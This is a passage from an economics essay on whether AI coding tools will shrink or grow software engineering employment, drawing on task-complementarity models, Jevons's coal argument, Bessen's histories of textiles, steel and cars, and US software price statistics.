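These limits are wide. If output per engineer rises by 14 percent and demand is completely inelastic, so that the firm sells the same amount as before, it needs about 12 percent fewer engineers. If engineers are a fifth of its staff, total headcount falls by about 2.5 percent. The data do not exclude either decline.

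The estimates are evidence against mass replacement of engineers at these firms up to March 2026. They can't show whether demand for software is elastic, because the productivity gain was too small for elasticity to make a visible difference. They also describe single firms, not the whole market.

### Why unlimited code gives a limited gain

Suppose ten people produce ten features a month. Each feature takes half a person-month of coding and half a person-month of other work, such as deciding what the feature should do, and reviewing, testing and releasing it. For the table, also suppose that people move freely to whatever work remains.

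| What AI speeds up | Person-months per feature | Features a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Writing, 10 times faster | 0.55 | 18 |
| Writing, instantly | 0.5 | 20 |
| Writing instantly, the rest 2 times faster | 0.25 | 40 |
| Writing instantly, the rest 10 times faster | 0.05 | 200 |

Output can at most double, however fast writing code becomes, because every feature still needs half a month of other work. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the five coders couldn't do that other work, output would not rise at all. Economists call the stages complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

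How much human work AI can save by automating coding depends on how much of the job is coding. A 2019 review of earlier studies, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite in an essay on software engineers, found estimates from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. If coding became instant, output would rise by about a tenth at the low estimate and to about 2.6 times its current level at the high one.

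Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly the stages complement each other. In their model, each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. If the arriving work grows by a factor of *A* and the effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* (theta) measures how heavily a stage depends on arriving work: the first 1 percent increase in that work raises output by *θ* percent. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well more arriving work makes up for missing human effort. If *σ* is below 1, there is a limit to how much output can rise, however large *A* becomes. With *θ* at 0.5, that limit is 26 percent if *σ* is 0.25, 100 percent if it is 0.5, and 700 percent if it is 0.75. If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no limit.

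The researchers fitted *θ* and *σ* to the pattern for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got values of about 0.75 and 0.25. With these values, autocomplete's 3.3-fold increase in code should raise releases by 9.1 percent, close to the 10.2 percent they observed. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.4 percent, so better autocomplete would add almost nothing.

The *σ* of 0.25 measures how poorly code substitutes for people to review it. In the earlier formula for cheaper AI, *σ* measures how easily AI replaces the people who used to write the code, and jobs grow whenever the elasticity of demand exceeds it. The elasticity of demand is plausibly above 0.25, but that doesn't show that jobs will grow, because 0.25 is not the *σ* in that formula. Firms in the Jellyfish data did cut the labor they spent on coding.

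The estimate is also fragile because it fits two numbers to five data points from a 2022 tool and assumes that nobody shifts effort from coding to review, which firms have since done. Interactive agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by far more than the fitted model predicts. The researchers attribute this to agents also helping at later stages, where fewer human steps remain to reduce the gain.

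Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model gives a more hopeful result, because people put their freed time into the remaining tasks. In the earlier example with 40 hours and four tasks, suppose a machine does three tasks at a quality of 10 and the worker spends all 40 hours on the fourth. Output is then 10 × 10 × 10 × 40, or 40,000. If the machine also does the fourth task at a quality of 10, output drops to 10,000. The machine would need a quality of 40 on that task to match the worker. The last human task is therefore hard to automate, but an employer might still accept the lower quality if the machine costs much less than a salary.

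### Can people keep the stages that remain?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that better AI will not remove people from software development. They compare the work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is building it, and the bottom is delivering something that a team has tested and takes responsibility for. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. They think more capable models will not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two.

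Deciding requires knowledge of users, markets, a company's priorities and sometimes regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time. But once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it equally well, so the decision no longer gives a company an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

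They argue that someone must be accountable for delivery. Today's AI is so unreliable, they write, that a company would risk its survival by shipping critical code it hadn't fully tested and understood. Even if AI became reliable, societies could use law and professional norms to keep people in charge. They expect engineers to become more like crane operators, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting.

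As evidence, they cite an eightfold increase in code on GitHub alongside a 30 percent increase in releases. (The eightfold figure is for interactive agents alone, for which releases increased 20 percent.) They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, in which only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits.

This evidence shows that people are the bottleneck now, but it doesn't show why. Today's AI is unreliable, and better models could fix that. The argument from accountability is stronger, but it shows only that someone must be responsible for the software, not how many hours of work that takes. One engineer could be responsible for a hundred times as much software if trustworthy tools did the checking. Similarly, a company may always want people to decide on its products, but it may not need more of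 them when it makes more software.

AI is already entering the later stages. Autocomplete only helped write code, while autonomous agents open complete pull requests. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

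A person may also take part in a review that involves an AI agent. In the November revision of Chen and Stratton's study, 79 percent of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Some projects handle large numbers of pull requests by limiting which ones they consider. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes how one project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people.

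The revision also simulates how the speed of review affects software output, according to Woodruff. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341 percent. If the same number of engineers produced each amount, buyers would have to want 1.6 times as much software in the first case and 4.4 times as much in the second to keep them all employed.

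### How quickly the evidence ages

The GitHub study measured developers' output only up to December 2025, and its app store data end in spring 2026. The effects changed even within that period. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits was stable through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of agents on lines of code at 30 percent in the first version of their paper and 44 percent in the second, which had only five more months of data. The second version also used a slightly different set of firms, which may explain part of the change.

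Models have improved a great deal since, and the pace may be rising. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published that November) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

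Well-specified tasks require the fewest decisions. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own everyday work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November 2026. On every task, all six recent models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious flaw in a reviewer. Epoch's tasks come mostly from research, so they are only indirect evidence about software, but they suggest that, as of late 2026, models are much worse at judgment than at execution.

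Companies may also get more from the models they already have. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but reorganizing can reduce problems such as a backlog of code waiting for review. Studies of firms that have only just adopted agents would miss these gains.

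### When no stage needs people

If AI eventually takes over the later stages too, the labor needed for each piece of software could fall faster than demand can plausibly grow. To keep every programmer employed, people would have to buy 100 times as much software if labor per unit fell by 99 percent, and 1,000 times as much if it fell by 99.9 percent.

A lower price can't produce such growth indefinitely. The earlier example of a $100 program with $50 of programming in its price shows this, even if demand is very elastic, with an elasticity of 3. If AI halves the programming labor per unit at no cost, the price falls to $75, sales grow 2.4-fold and employment rises by 19 percent. If AI removes 90 percent of the labor, the price falls to $55 and sales grow sixfold, but employment falls by 40 percent from its original level. If AI removes 99 percent, employment falls by 92 percent. If AI did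 all the programming for free, the price would fall only to $50 and sales would grow only eightfold, while programming employment would be zero.

A higher elasticity only postpones the decline. At an elasticity of 5, employment doubles when AI removes 90 percent of the labor needed per unit of software, but falls to 70 percent below its starting level when AI removes 99 percent.

The result would be different if the other costs fell too, for instance because AI also handled sales and support, and computing kept getting cheaper. If the price of software and the labor needed to produce each unit both fell by 99 percent, an elasticity of just 1.5 would multiply employment by ten. But people would have to buy 1,000 times as much software, and demand would have to stay that elastic throughout the fall in price.

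The amount of human work left in each program therefore matters as much as whether any is left. In the $100 example with an elasticity of 3, employment stays above its starting level as long as each program takes at least 24 percent of the programming labor it takes today, which corresponds to a 4.2-fold rise in productivity. In the simulation where review speeds up as fast as coding, productivity rises slightly more than that by 2031. If a law required human sign-off that took 2 percent of today's labor per program, and AI did everything else, about 15 of every 100 programmers would still have jobs.

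## What coal, cloth, steel and cars show about elastic demand

People who expect AI to create programming jobs often argue from history, and the oldest of these arguments is about coal. In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that coal would run out, and a common reply was that better engines and furnaces would make the remaining supply last. Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, called this reply "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that using coal more efficiently would lead the country to burn more of it.

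### Jevons's argument

Jevons wrote that an industry's coal consumption is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. Suppose ironmakers learn to smelt a ton of iron with less coal. Their profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and people buy more iron. Eventually the number of furnaces grows so much that total coal consumption rises, even though each furnace burns less.

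Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. Jevons wrote that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". By 1850 the best engines did about 14 times as much work per bushel of coal as engines had less than a century earlier, and each improvement had made steam worth using for something new. Jevons expected further improvements to bring steam to ploughing, sewage pumping and most shipping.

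He thought labor worked the same way. New machinery puts people out of work at first, but cheaper products sell so much better that employment eventually grows. He believed seamstresses, for example, had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived.

Jevons made an exception for household coal, about a third of the total. He thought that if families burned less, most of the saved coal would stay in the ground. He also accepted that a single industry might use less coal after becoming more efficient, but he expected its progress to stimulate other industries that also burned coal.

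Jevons's argument holds only if demand for the things people make with coal is elastic enough, but he did not put a number on that condition. If coal were the only cost of steam power, the threshold would be an elasticity of one, as in the simplest case for programmers. For iron, the threshold is much higher. Suppose coal is a fifth of the cost of iron and furnaces halve the coal they need per ton. The price of iron then falls by only 10 percent, but sales must double to keep coal consumption from falling, which requires an elasticity of 6.6.

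Coal consumption can also grow because steam replaces alternatives such as horses or sails. This is the substitution effect from the earlier formula, and it accounts for much of the growth that Jevons predicted.

His most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironworks cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Even if coal had been the whole cost of iron, the coal savings alone could explain this growth only if the elasticity of demand for iron were about 3. But Britain was also building railways and factories, which increased the demand for iron at any given price. The effect of lower prices and the effect of this large demand shift can't be separated using the Scottish figures alone.

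### How much of an energy saving people take back

Energy economists have since tried to measure what Jevons described, which they call the rebound effect. The rebound is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people respond to the lower cost. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10, but if its owner runs it more and uses up 1 of the 10 saved, the rebound is 10 percent. Jevons's prediction requires a rebound above 100 percent, which economists call backfire.

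If the elasticity of demand for cooling with respect to its running cost is 0.5, the rebound cancels about half of a small saving. Backfire therefore requires an elasticity above one. If AI halved the labor in each piece of software, a 50 percent rebound would mean that a quarter of programmers lost their jobs instead of half.

Gillingham and colleagues conclude that existing research gives little support to backfire. But their analysis of direct rebound covers consumers, such as drivers and owners of air conditioners, and Jevons had left household coal out of his argument. He cared most about rebound across a whole economy, and Gillingham and colleagues say economists know little about that, especially when more efficient energy use leads to further inventions.

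Estimates for whole economies are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, most of which estimated a rebound of 50 percent or more. The studies use very different methods, and 21 rely on computer models of the economy, whose results depend partly on the modelers' assumptions.

Total energy use is a poor guide to the size of the rebound. According to Brockway and colleagues, the energy the world used per dollar of GDP fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1971 and 2018, while total use grew by 1.8 percent a year. That growth in energy use isn't enough to establish backfire, because the world economy grew by 3.1 percent a year, and much of that economic growth would probably have happened without better engines and appliances.

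### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) provides the best historical evidence that higher productivity can add jobs for a long time. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, assembled figures on output, employment, hours and trade for the US cotton textile, steel and motor vehicle industries. He measured output in physical quantities (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks) without adjusting for quality.

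In all three industries, employment grew for decades while productivity rose quickly. During the nineteenth century, labor productivity in cotton textiles increased nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth increased 100-fold. Later, productivity kept rising but demand no longer kept up, so employment fell. Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from about 350,000 to 16,000 in textile mills and from about 550,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

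| | Cotton textiles | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Productivity growth per year | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

The elasticities come from curves that Bessen fitted to consumption per person. He dates the first cotton figure to 1810, although the data behind the curve begin in 1820. He used labor productivity instead of price because the price records are shorter and more erratic. This is reasonable for textiles and steel, where productivity closely tracked the ratio of wages to prices. For cars he had no comparable price series, so the 6.77 depends on the assumption that prices followed productivity there too. In the 2019 chapter, Bessen calls all these estimates "very rough".

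### How demand fills up

Bessen explains the decline in elasticity with an idea the French engineer Jules Dupuit wrote about in 1844. Dupuit observed that people value some uses of a product more than others. When stone gets cheaper, existing buyers pay less, and other people start using it to pave roads or replace brick.

Cloth is similar. In the early nineteenth century, Bessen writes, the average adult had one set of clothing. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and further price cuts mainly led people to buy curtains and upholstery.

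A small example shows how this affects employment. Suppose people have 1,000 possible uses for a yard of cloth each day, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100. They buy a yard for every use worth more than the price. A weaver earns $90 a day and at first makes one yard a day. Wages are the only cost, so a yard costs $90.

| Yards per weaver | Price | Yards sold | Weavers | Elasticity at this price |
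|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| 1.8 | $50 | 500 | 278 | 1 |
| 3 | $30 | 700 | 233 | 0.43 |
| 9 | $10 | 900 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 18 | $5 | 950 | 53 | 0.05 |

The first productivity gain, of only 80 percent, lowers the price enough to multiply sales by five, and employment almost triples. The last gain doubles productivity but raises sales by just 50 yards, because people already have cloth for nearly every worthwhile use. Employment peaks at a price of $50, where the elasticity falls below one. Demand can be satiated in this way even if people's tastes don't change.

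Bessen proves that elasticity falls from above one to below one not only when values are spread evenly, as in the example, but also for several other common patterns. For his three industries he used the lognormal distribution, in which most uses have modest value and a few have very high value. This distribution closely fits the history of consumption.

Satiation isn't mathematically inevitable, though. If every halving of the price multiplied the number of worthwhile uses by the same factor, elasticity would never fall. Inventions can also create new uses.

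Putting Bessen's estimates back into his formula shows when each industry reached the turning point, where elasticity falls below one. Cotton reached it after productivity had risen about ninefold, and steel and cars after about sixfold, counting from the dates of the early elasticities. Americans were then buying, per person, about a quarter of the cotton cloth they eventually would, about half of the steel and 70 percent of the cars. Demand can therefore become inelastic while people still have many unmet needs.

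Employment did not have to fall at once, because the number of buyers was growing. The US population increased almost eightfold between 1820 and 1900. Bessen's model accounts for this growth by multiplying consumption per person by population, but some of the new mill jobs still came from population growth rather than cheaper cloth.

### Incomes, imports and the choice of industries

Americans also became much richer. Between 1810 and 2011, real GDP per person rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. Bessen takes this as a sign that prices mattered far more than incomes. But his own model, in which the price is the wage divided by productivity, suggests a more even split between the two. If wages grew about as fast as GDP per person, the real price of cloth fell only about 27-fold, and higher pay accounted for the rest of the increase in how much cloth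 people could afford.

The basic version of the model assumes that a 1 percent wage rise increases demand as much as a 1 percent price cut. If people respond more to income than to price, the early elasticities are too high. Bessen found no statistically significant separate income effect, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

For cars, the version with a separate income effect fits the data as well as the basic version and implies a much wider spread of elasticities. When people are buying 5 percent of the eventual maximum, the elasticity is 4.2 in the basic version and 1.3 in the version with the income effect. Both are above one, but they imply very different growth in jobs.

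The timing favors falling prices over rising incomes as the explanation. Consumption of cloth, steel and cars took off after the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Incomes were rising before and after these dates, so they can't easily explain why demand for each product accelerated when it did.

Some early demand for steel and cars came at the expense of other products, as steel rails replaced iron ones and cars replaced horse-drawn vehicles. US production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Job growth in car manufacturing therefore overstates the number of jobs that cheap cars added to the whole economy.

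Rising productivity explains more of the later decline in textile and steel jobs than imports do. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 percent of the steel jobs, to rising productivity without enough new demand. After 1995, productivity explains only about a third of the textile losses. Most of the rest came from the collapse of American clothing manufacturing, which had bought the cloth. Americans kept buying clothes, but from factories abroad. Similarly, strong demand for software would not guarantee jobs for programmers in any one country.

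A more serious problem is the choice of industries. All three became enormous, and there is rarely a century of statistics on inventions that found few buyers. In American farming, labor productivity in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year from the mid-nineteenth century to the early twentieth, not much slower than in cotton mills, but agriculture's share of employment fell. Bessen cites other research that finds the same rise and fall of employment across manufacturing in many countries, so his three cases are not unusual, but they can't show how often higher productivity leads to a long period of job growth.

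Bessen's curves also depend on hindsight. He could estimate the maximum demand for cloth because his data include the decades when consumption leveled off. An economist in 1850 would have seen a high elasticity but could not have known how long it would last. People who study software today may be in the same position.

### Tellers, bookkeepers and paralegals

Programming is more like a service than like making cloth, so evidence from office work may be more relevant. ITIF's *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen* (2020), a podcast from a technology policy institute, lists banking with textiles and steel among the industries in which new technology expanded the workforce. The usual example is the American bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the routine work, so each branch needed fewer tellers. But branches also became cheaper to run, banks opened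 more of them, and the total number of tellers held up for decades. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, banks must have 50% more branches to employ the same number of tellers.

This is weaker evidence for elastic demand than it first appears. In the same period, lawmakers were relaxing limits on where banks could open branches, so banks would have opened more even without the machines. Cash machines had automated some of the work inside a branch, but teller numbers fell later, when online and phone banking gave customers less reason to visit one.

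The bookkeepers' case is more worrying for programmers. From around 1980, spreadsheets and accounting software made financial calculations much cheaper, and businesses wanted many more of them, such as budgets, forecasts and comparisons of plans. Demand for the work was probably elastic. But the new jobs went largely to accountants and financial analysts, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell. Something similar could happen in software, with the new jobs going to software developers rather than computer programmers.

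Legal work is a more encouraging example. Software now searches large collections of documents for evidence, which used to take people many hours. Bessen notes that paralegal employment increased as the market for these programs boomed, but he doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

Bessen also compared 227 US industries between 1984 and 2007. He expected computers to be better for jobs outside manufacturing, where he thought demand was further from satiation. In his main estimate, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and with growth about 1 percent a year faster elsewhere, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. When he compared each industry only with itself over time, both effects were negative. With another method, meant to rule out the possibility that growing industries just buy more computers, the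 effect was clearly positive outside manufacturing and close to zero within it. Manufacturing does worse in every estimate, but whether computers added jobs elsewhere depends on the method.

### Are programmers like coal or like horses?

Physics limited how little coal a steam engine or furnace could use, but it sets no minimum on the human labor needed to make a piece of software. In Jevons's day, a good ordinary steam engine burned about 4 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. According to the figures he cites, even a perfect engine working at the usual temperatures would need 1.86 pounds. That would save just over half the coal, so demand for steam power would only have to about double to keep coal use from falling.

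Coal was also the input that became more useful as engines improved. Steam engines replaced the horses, windmills and sailing ships that had previously done the work. In Jevons's example, one steamship with a crew of 21 could carry as much coal to London in a year as sixteen sailing ships with 144 men in total. To keep all those sailors employed, the trade would have had to grow almost sevenfold. If AI takes over programming tasks, the closest equivalent of coal may be computer chips and electricity, and their use could rise sharply while programmers lose work as the sailors did.

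The coal analogy works for programmers as long as each piece of software still needs some of their time and AI makes that time more productive. Nineteenth-century weavers were in this position, because machines did more and more of the weaving but mills still needed people to run them. Automation has rarely eliminated a whole occupation. Bessen attributes the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, mainly to automation.

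An optimist can make a good case from these histories. Researchers have so far measured productivity gains of around 15 to 30 percent for programmers, far smaller than the sixfold to ninefold gains in cotton, steel and cars before demand became inelastic. If software is near the beginning of a similar curve, AI could add programming jobs for a long time, and faster progress would add them sooner. Bessen, who applied the same reasoning to software developers in 2026, expects demand to be elastic where a technology serves large unmet needs.

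A pessimist can accept all of Bessen's data and still expect job losses. Software has been getting cheaper to make for decades, so much of the phase in which demand is elastic may already be over. Productivity could also grow much faster than in the past. At 3 percent a year, roughly the rate in nineteenth-century cotton mills, a ninefold gain takes about 75 years. If AI brought the same gain in ten years, a programmer could see employment boom and then decline within a single career. Cotton workers had generations to adjust, and many people who would have become weavers in 1960 took other jobs instead.

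Bessen wrote in 2019 that his argument applied only to the next ten or twenty years, because after that markets might become saturated and AI might completely replace people in many more occupations.

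## What decades of software prices and output reveal

Software's own history of rising productivity, like that of cloth and steel, offers evidence for elastic demand. In March 2026 Bessen used this history to explain why three years of AI tools had not reduced the number of software developers in the United States. He calculated that the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers even though each produced more. Developer employment reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

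Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic. He argues that higher productivity increases demand by improving quality and making new products possible, as well as by lowering prices. Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while the profession grew, so he finds it hard to see why another 50 percent increase from AI would shrink the profession. He accepts that demand could be satiated, as it was for cloth, or that software might one day need no human labor, but he expects neither soon.

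AI is the latest in a long line of tools that save programmers' time. The first programmers wrote instructions in the numeric code of a particular machine. From the 1950s, compilers let them write in languages closer to algebra or English and translated the result into machine code. Bessen lists later advances such as automated testing, cloud computing, which lets firms rent computers over the internet, and open-source software, which anyone can reuse for free. Meanwhile, the amount of software that US businesses bought or built each year rose about 670-fold between 1970 and 2025, after adjusting for price changes, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*.

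But employment and productivity can rise together even if demand is inelastic. Between 2003 and 2025, smartphones appeared, fast internet connections became normal and the economy grew. Bessen's figures combine the effect of these changes on demand with the response to lower prices.

### Splitting the growth in two

The official price of software fell by 31 percent between 2003 and 2025, or 1.7 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. Overall US prices rose by roughly 70 percent over the same years, so software became about 60 percent cheaper relative to other things. The same inflation-adjusted spending therefore bought about 2.5 times as much software in 2025 as in 2003.

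Real output rose 7.1-fold. If the elasticity of demand was *e* throughout, lower prices multiplied output by 2.5<sup>*e*</sup>, and a shift in demand must account for the rest. The two factors multiply to 7.1 in every row of this table, apart from rounding.

| Elasticity | Growth from lower prices | Growth from the demand shift | Developers in 2025 for every 100 in 2003, without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
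| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.5-fold | 63 |
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 99 |
| 2 | 6.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 245 |

All three rows fit the official figures equally well, so we cannot infer the elasticity from total output, prices and employment alone. The number of developers rose to about 283 for every 100 in 2003. With an elasticity of 2, lower prices alone would have produced most of that increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have shrunk the profession by more than a third, but the shift in demand would have more than offset the loss.

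The figures put a ceiling on the elasticity. At about 2.2, lower prices explain all of the growth in software output since 2003. A higher value would mean that something else had reduced demand over that period, which is hard to believe. The US economy grew by roughly 60 percent after inflation in those years. If that growth raised demand for software in proportion, the ceiling drops to about 1.6, and allowing for smartphones and the internet would lower it further.

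Bessen's argument has a good defense here because it covers new products as well as lower prices. If more productive programmers invent the products that shift demand, then higher productivity causes part of the shift, and AI could cause more of it. This is probably true of some software. But smartphones and fast internet connections depended heavily on better chips, screens, batteries and networks. Making programmers faster with AI won't necessarily lead to an equally important new device.

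### Booms and busts

In the official figures, software output did not grow fastest when prices fell fastest, as it should have if lower prices were the main cause of growth. The last column of the next table gives the elasticity needed for the fall in price to explain all of the growth in each period.

| Period | Price, change per year | Real output, change per year | Elasticity if price explained everything |
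|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | −1.7% | +21.1% | 11 |
| 2000–2003 | −2.6% | +2.3% | 0.9 |
| 2003–2022 | −1.9% | +9.5% | 4.7 |
| 2022–2025 | −0.4% | +8.3% | 19 |

Adjusting for general inflation lowers all four values, but they still range from about 0.5 to nearly 6. Buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much within a few years. Over periods this short, shifts in demand outweigh the effect of price. In the late 1990s, companies were moving online and repairing old programs that could not handle the year 2000. After the dot-com crash they cut back, even though software prices were falling faster than before.

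The last two rows also show why productivity growth sped up after 2022, which is Bessen's most striking result. Output per developer grew faster only because the number of developers grew more slowly, by about 2 percent a year instead of 5. Output growth itself slowed from 9.5 to 8.3 percent a year. (The record of February 2026 is a single month's figure and is not part of these averages.) If demand were elastic and nothing else had changed, faster productivity growth should have sped up hiring.

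But interest rates also rose, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Besides, software prices fell too little relative to other prices for demand to respond much. Between 2022 and 2024 the software index rose by 0.8 percent, while general prices rose by 6.1 percent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*. With an elasticity of one, that relative fall would explain about 5 percent growth in output, but output grew by 14 percent. The slowdown may also be over, since the bureau's quarterly figures show real software investment almost 14 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before.

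### How statisticians put a price on software

All of these calculations rely on the official price index, and software is unusually hard to price because the product itself changes. An accounting program has changed much more in the past twenty years than a ton of steel has. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the handbook for the US national accounts, describes separate methods for packaged software, custom software and software that firms build for themselves.

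Packaged software is sold in a standard form to many customers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects its prices from publishers. Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* how the bureau adjusts these prices when a new version has major improvements. The publisher estimates what the improvements cost to develop and how many copies of the old version it sold. The bureau then treats the development cost per copy as better quality rather than a price increase.

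The Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that this method still misses some improvements, so it lowers the index by about another 3.2 percent a year, based on studies that estimate what buyers pay for individual features. In the bureau's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, packaged software became 2.9 percent cheaper a year between 2003 and 2024, a smaller decline than the adjustment alone would produce. If the bureau applied the same adjustment throughout that period, the prices that publishers reported rose slightly.

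Subscriptions add another difficulty. According to Fleming, they grew from 48 percent of worldwide software revenue in 2016 to 73 percent in 2022. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics began collecting subscription prices only in 2022, when it revised its industry categories. Before that, the index followed license prices, a shrinking part of the market.

In-house software has no market price, because the firm that builds it also uses it. The bureau's statisticians value it at what it cost to make. They multiply the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, halve the result on the assumption that these people spend half their time on new or improved software, and add other costs. They need a price to turn this value into a quantity, so they take a weighted average of the price of packaged software and an index of input costs, mainly wages. They lower the cost index to allow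 for rising productivity, but they base that allowance largely on a broad productivity index rather than a measure of what programmers produce. Custom software, which an outside firm writes for one customer, has a market value, but they estimate its price in the same way.

Suppose a bank employs 100 programmers at $100,000 each. By this method, ignoring other costs, they produce $5 million of new software a year. Then AI doubles their output. If the bank keeps everyone at the same pay, the official value is still $5 million. If the price index allows for a 1 percent productivity gain, measured output rises by about 1 percent, even though the bank gets twice as much software. If the bank instead lays off half the programmers and builds as much software as before, measured output falls by half.

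Measured productivity for in-house software is therefore close to whatever the statisticians assumed. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) likewise argue in *The Customer Is the Builder* that if AI agents let the same staff build more, the national accounts won't show it. By their figures, in-house software made up 13.3 percent of US software investment in 2025 and packaged software 49.6 percent. That leaves about 37 percent for custom software, so wages influence the price of roughly half of all software investment.

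Between 1985 and 2003, the official price of packaged software fell by 78 percent, while that of in-house software fell by 2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Most of this gap probably comes from how statisticians measure prices, because programmers writing in-house software at banks used many of the same languages and tools as programmers at software publishers.

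Output per developer has two further weaknesses as a measure. First, Bessen's output growth matches the bureau's index of business investment in software, which leaves out software built into cars and appliances because the bureau counts that work as research and development. The developers who write this software may still appear in the employment figures, even though their product is missing from output. Second, reclassifying computer programmers as developers makes developer employment seem to grow and output per developer seem to fall.

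### What happens if the true price fell faster

Most economists who have studied software prices think the official index falls too slowly. Fleming cites earlier work by David Byrne and Carol Corrado, who estimated that prices fell 5.5 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 3.5 percent from 2004 to 2008 and 4.1 percent from 2008 to 2014. Fleming estimates that prices fell 6.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0 percent in the official index. This raises measured growth in real software spending between 2007 and 2021 from 9.0 to 13.4 percent a year.

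Fleming treats a company's technology department as a small producer that combines developers with cloud services, purchased programs, free open-source code and imported work. Fleming calculates the price of its software as an average of what these inputs cost, reduced by productivity growth. This is more realistic than an index based mostly on wages and license prices. But productivity inside these departments is just as hard to observe, so Fleming assumes that it follows revenue per developer at companies that sell software and related services. If that revenue rises because sellers gain market power, the method would overstate how quickly software became cheaper.

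If software prices fell faster than the official index shows, output and productivity grew faster too, but the case for elastic demand is no stronger. Suppose the index understated the price decline by Fleming's margin from 2003 to 2025. Output per developer would then have grown by almost 9 percent a year before 2022, more than twice Bessen's figure. If lower prices explained all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.6 instead of 2.2. If demand also kept pace with the economy, the elasticity would be at most about 1.3. These estimates move toward one because elasticity here is the ratio of output growth to the price decline, and the correction adds the same amount to both.

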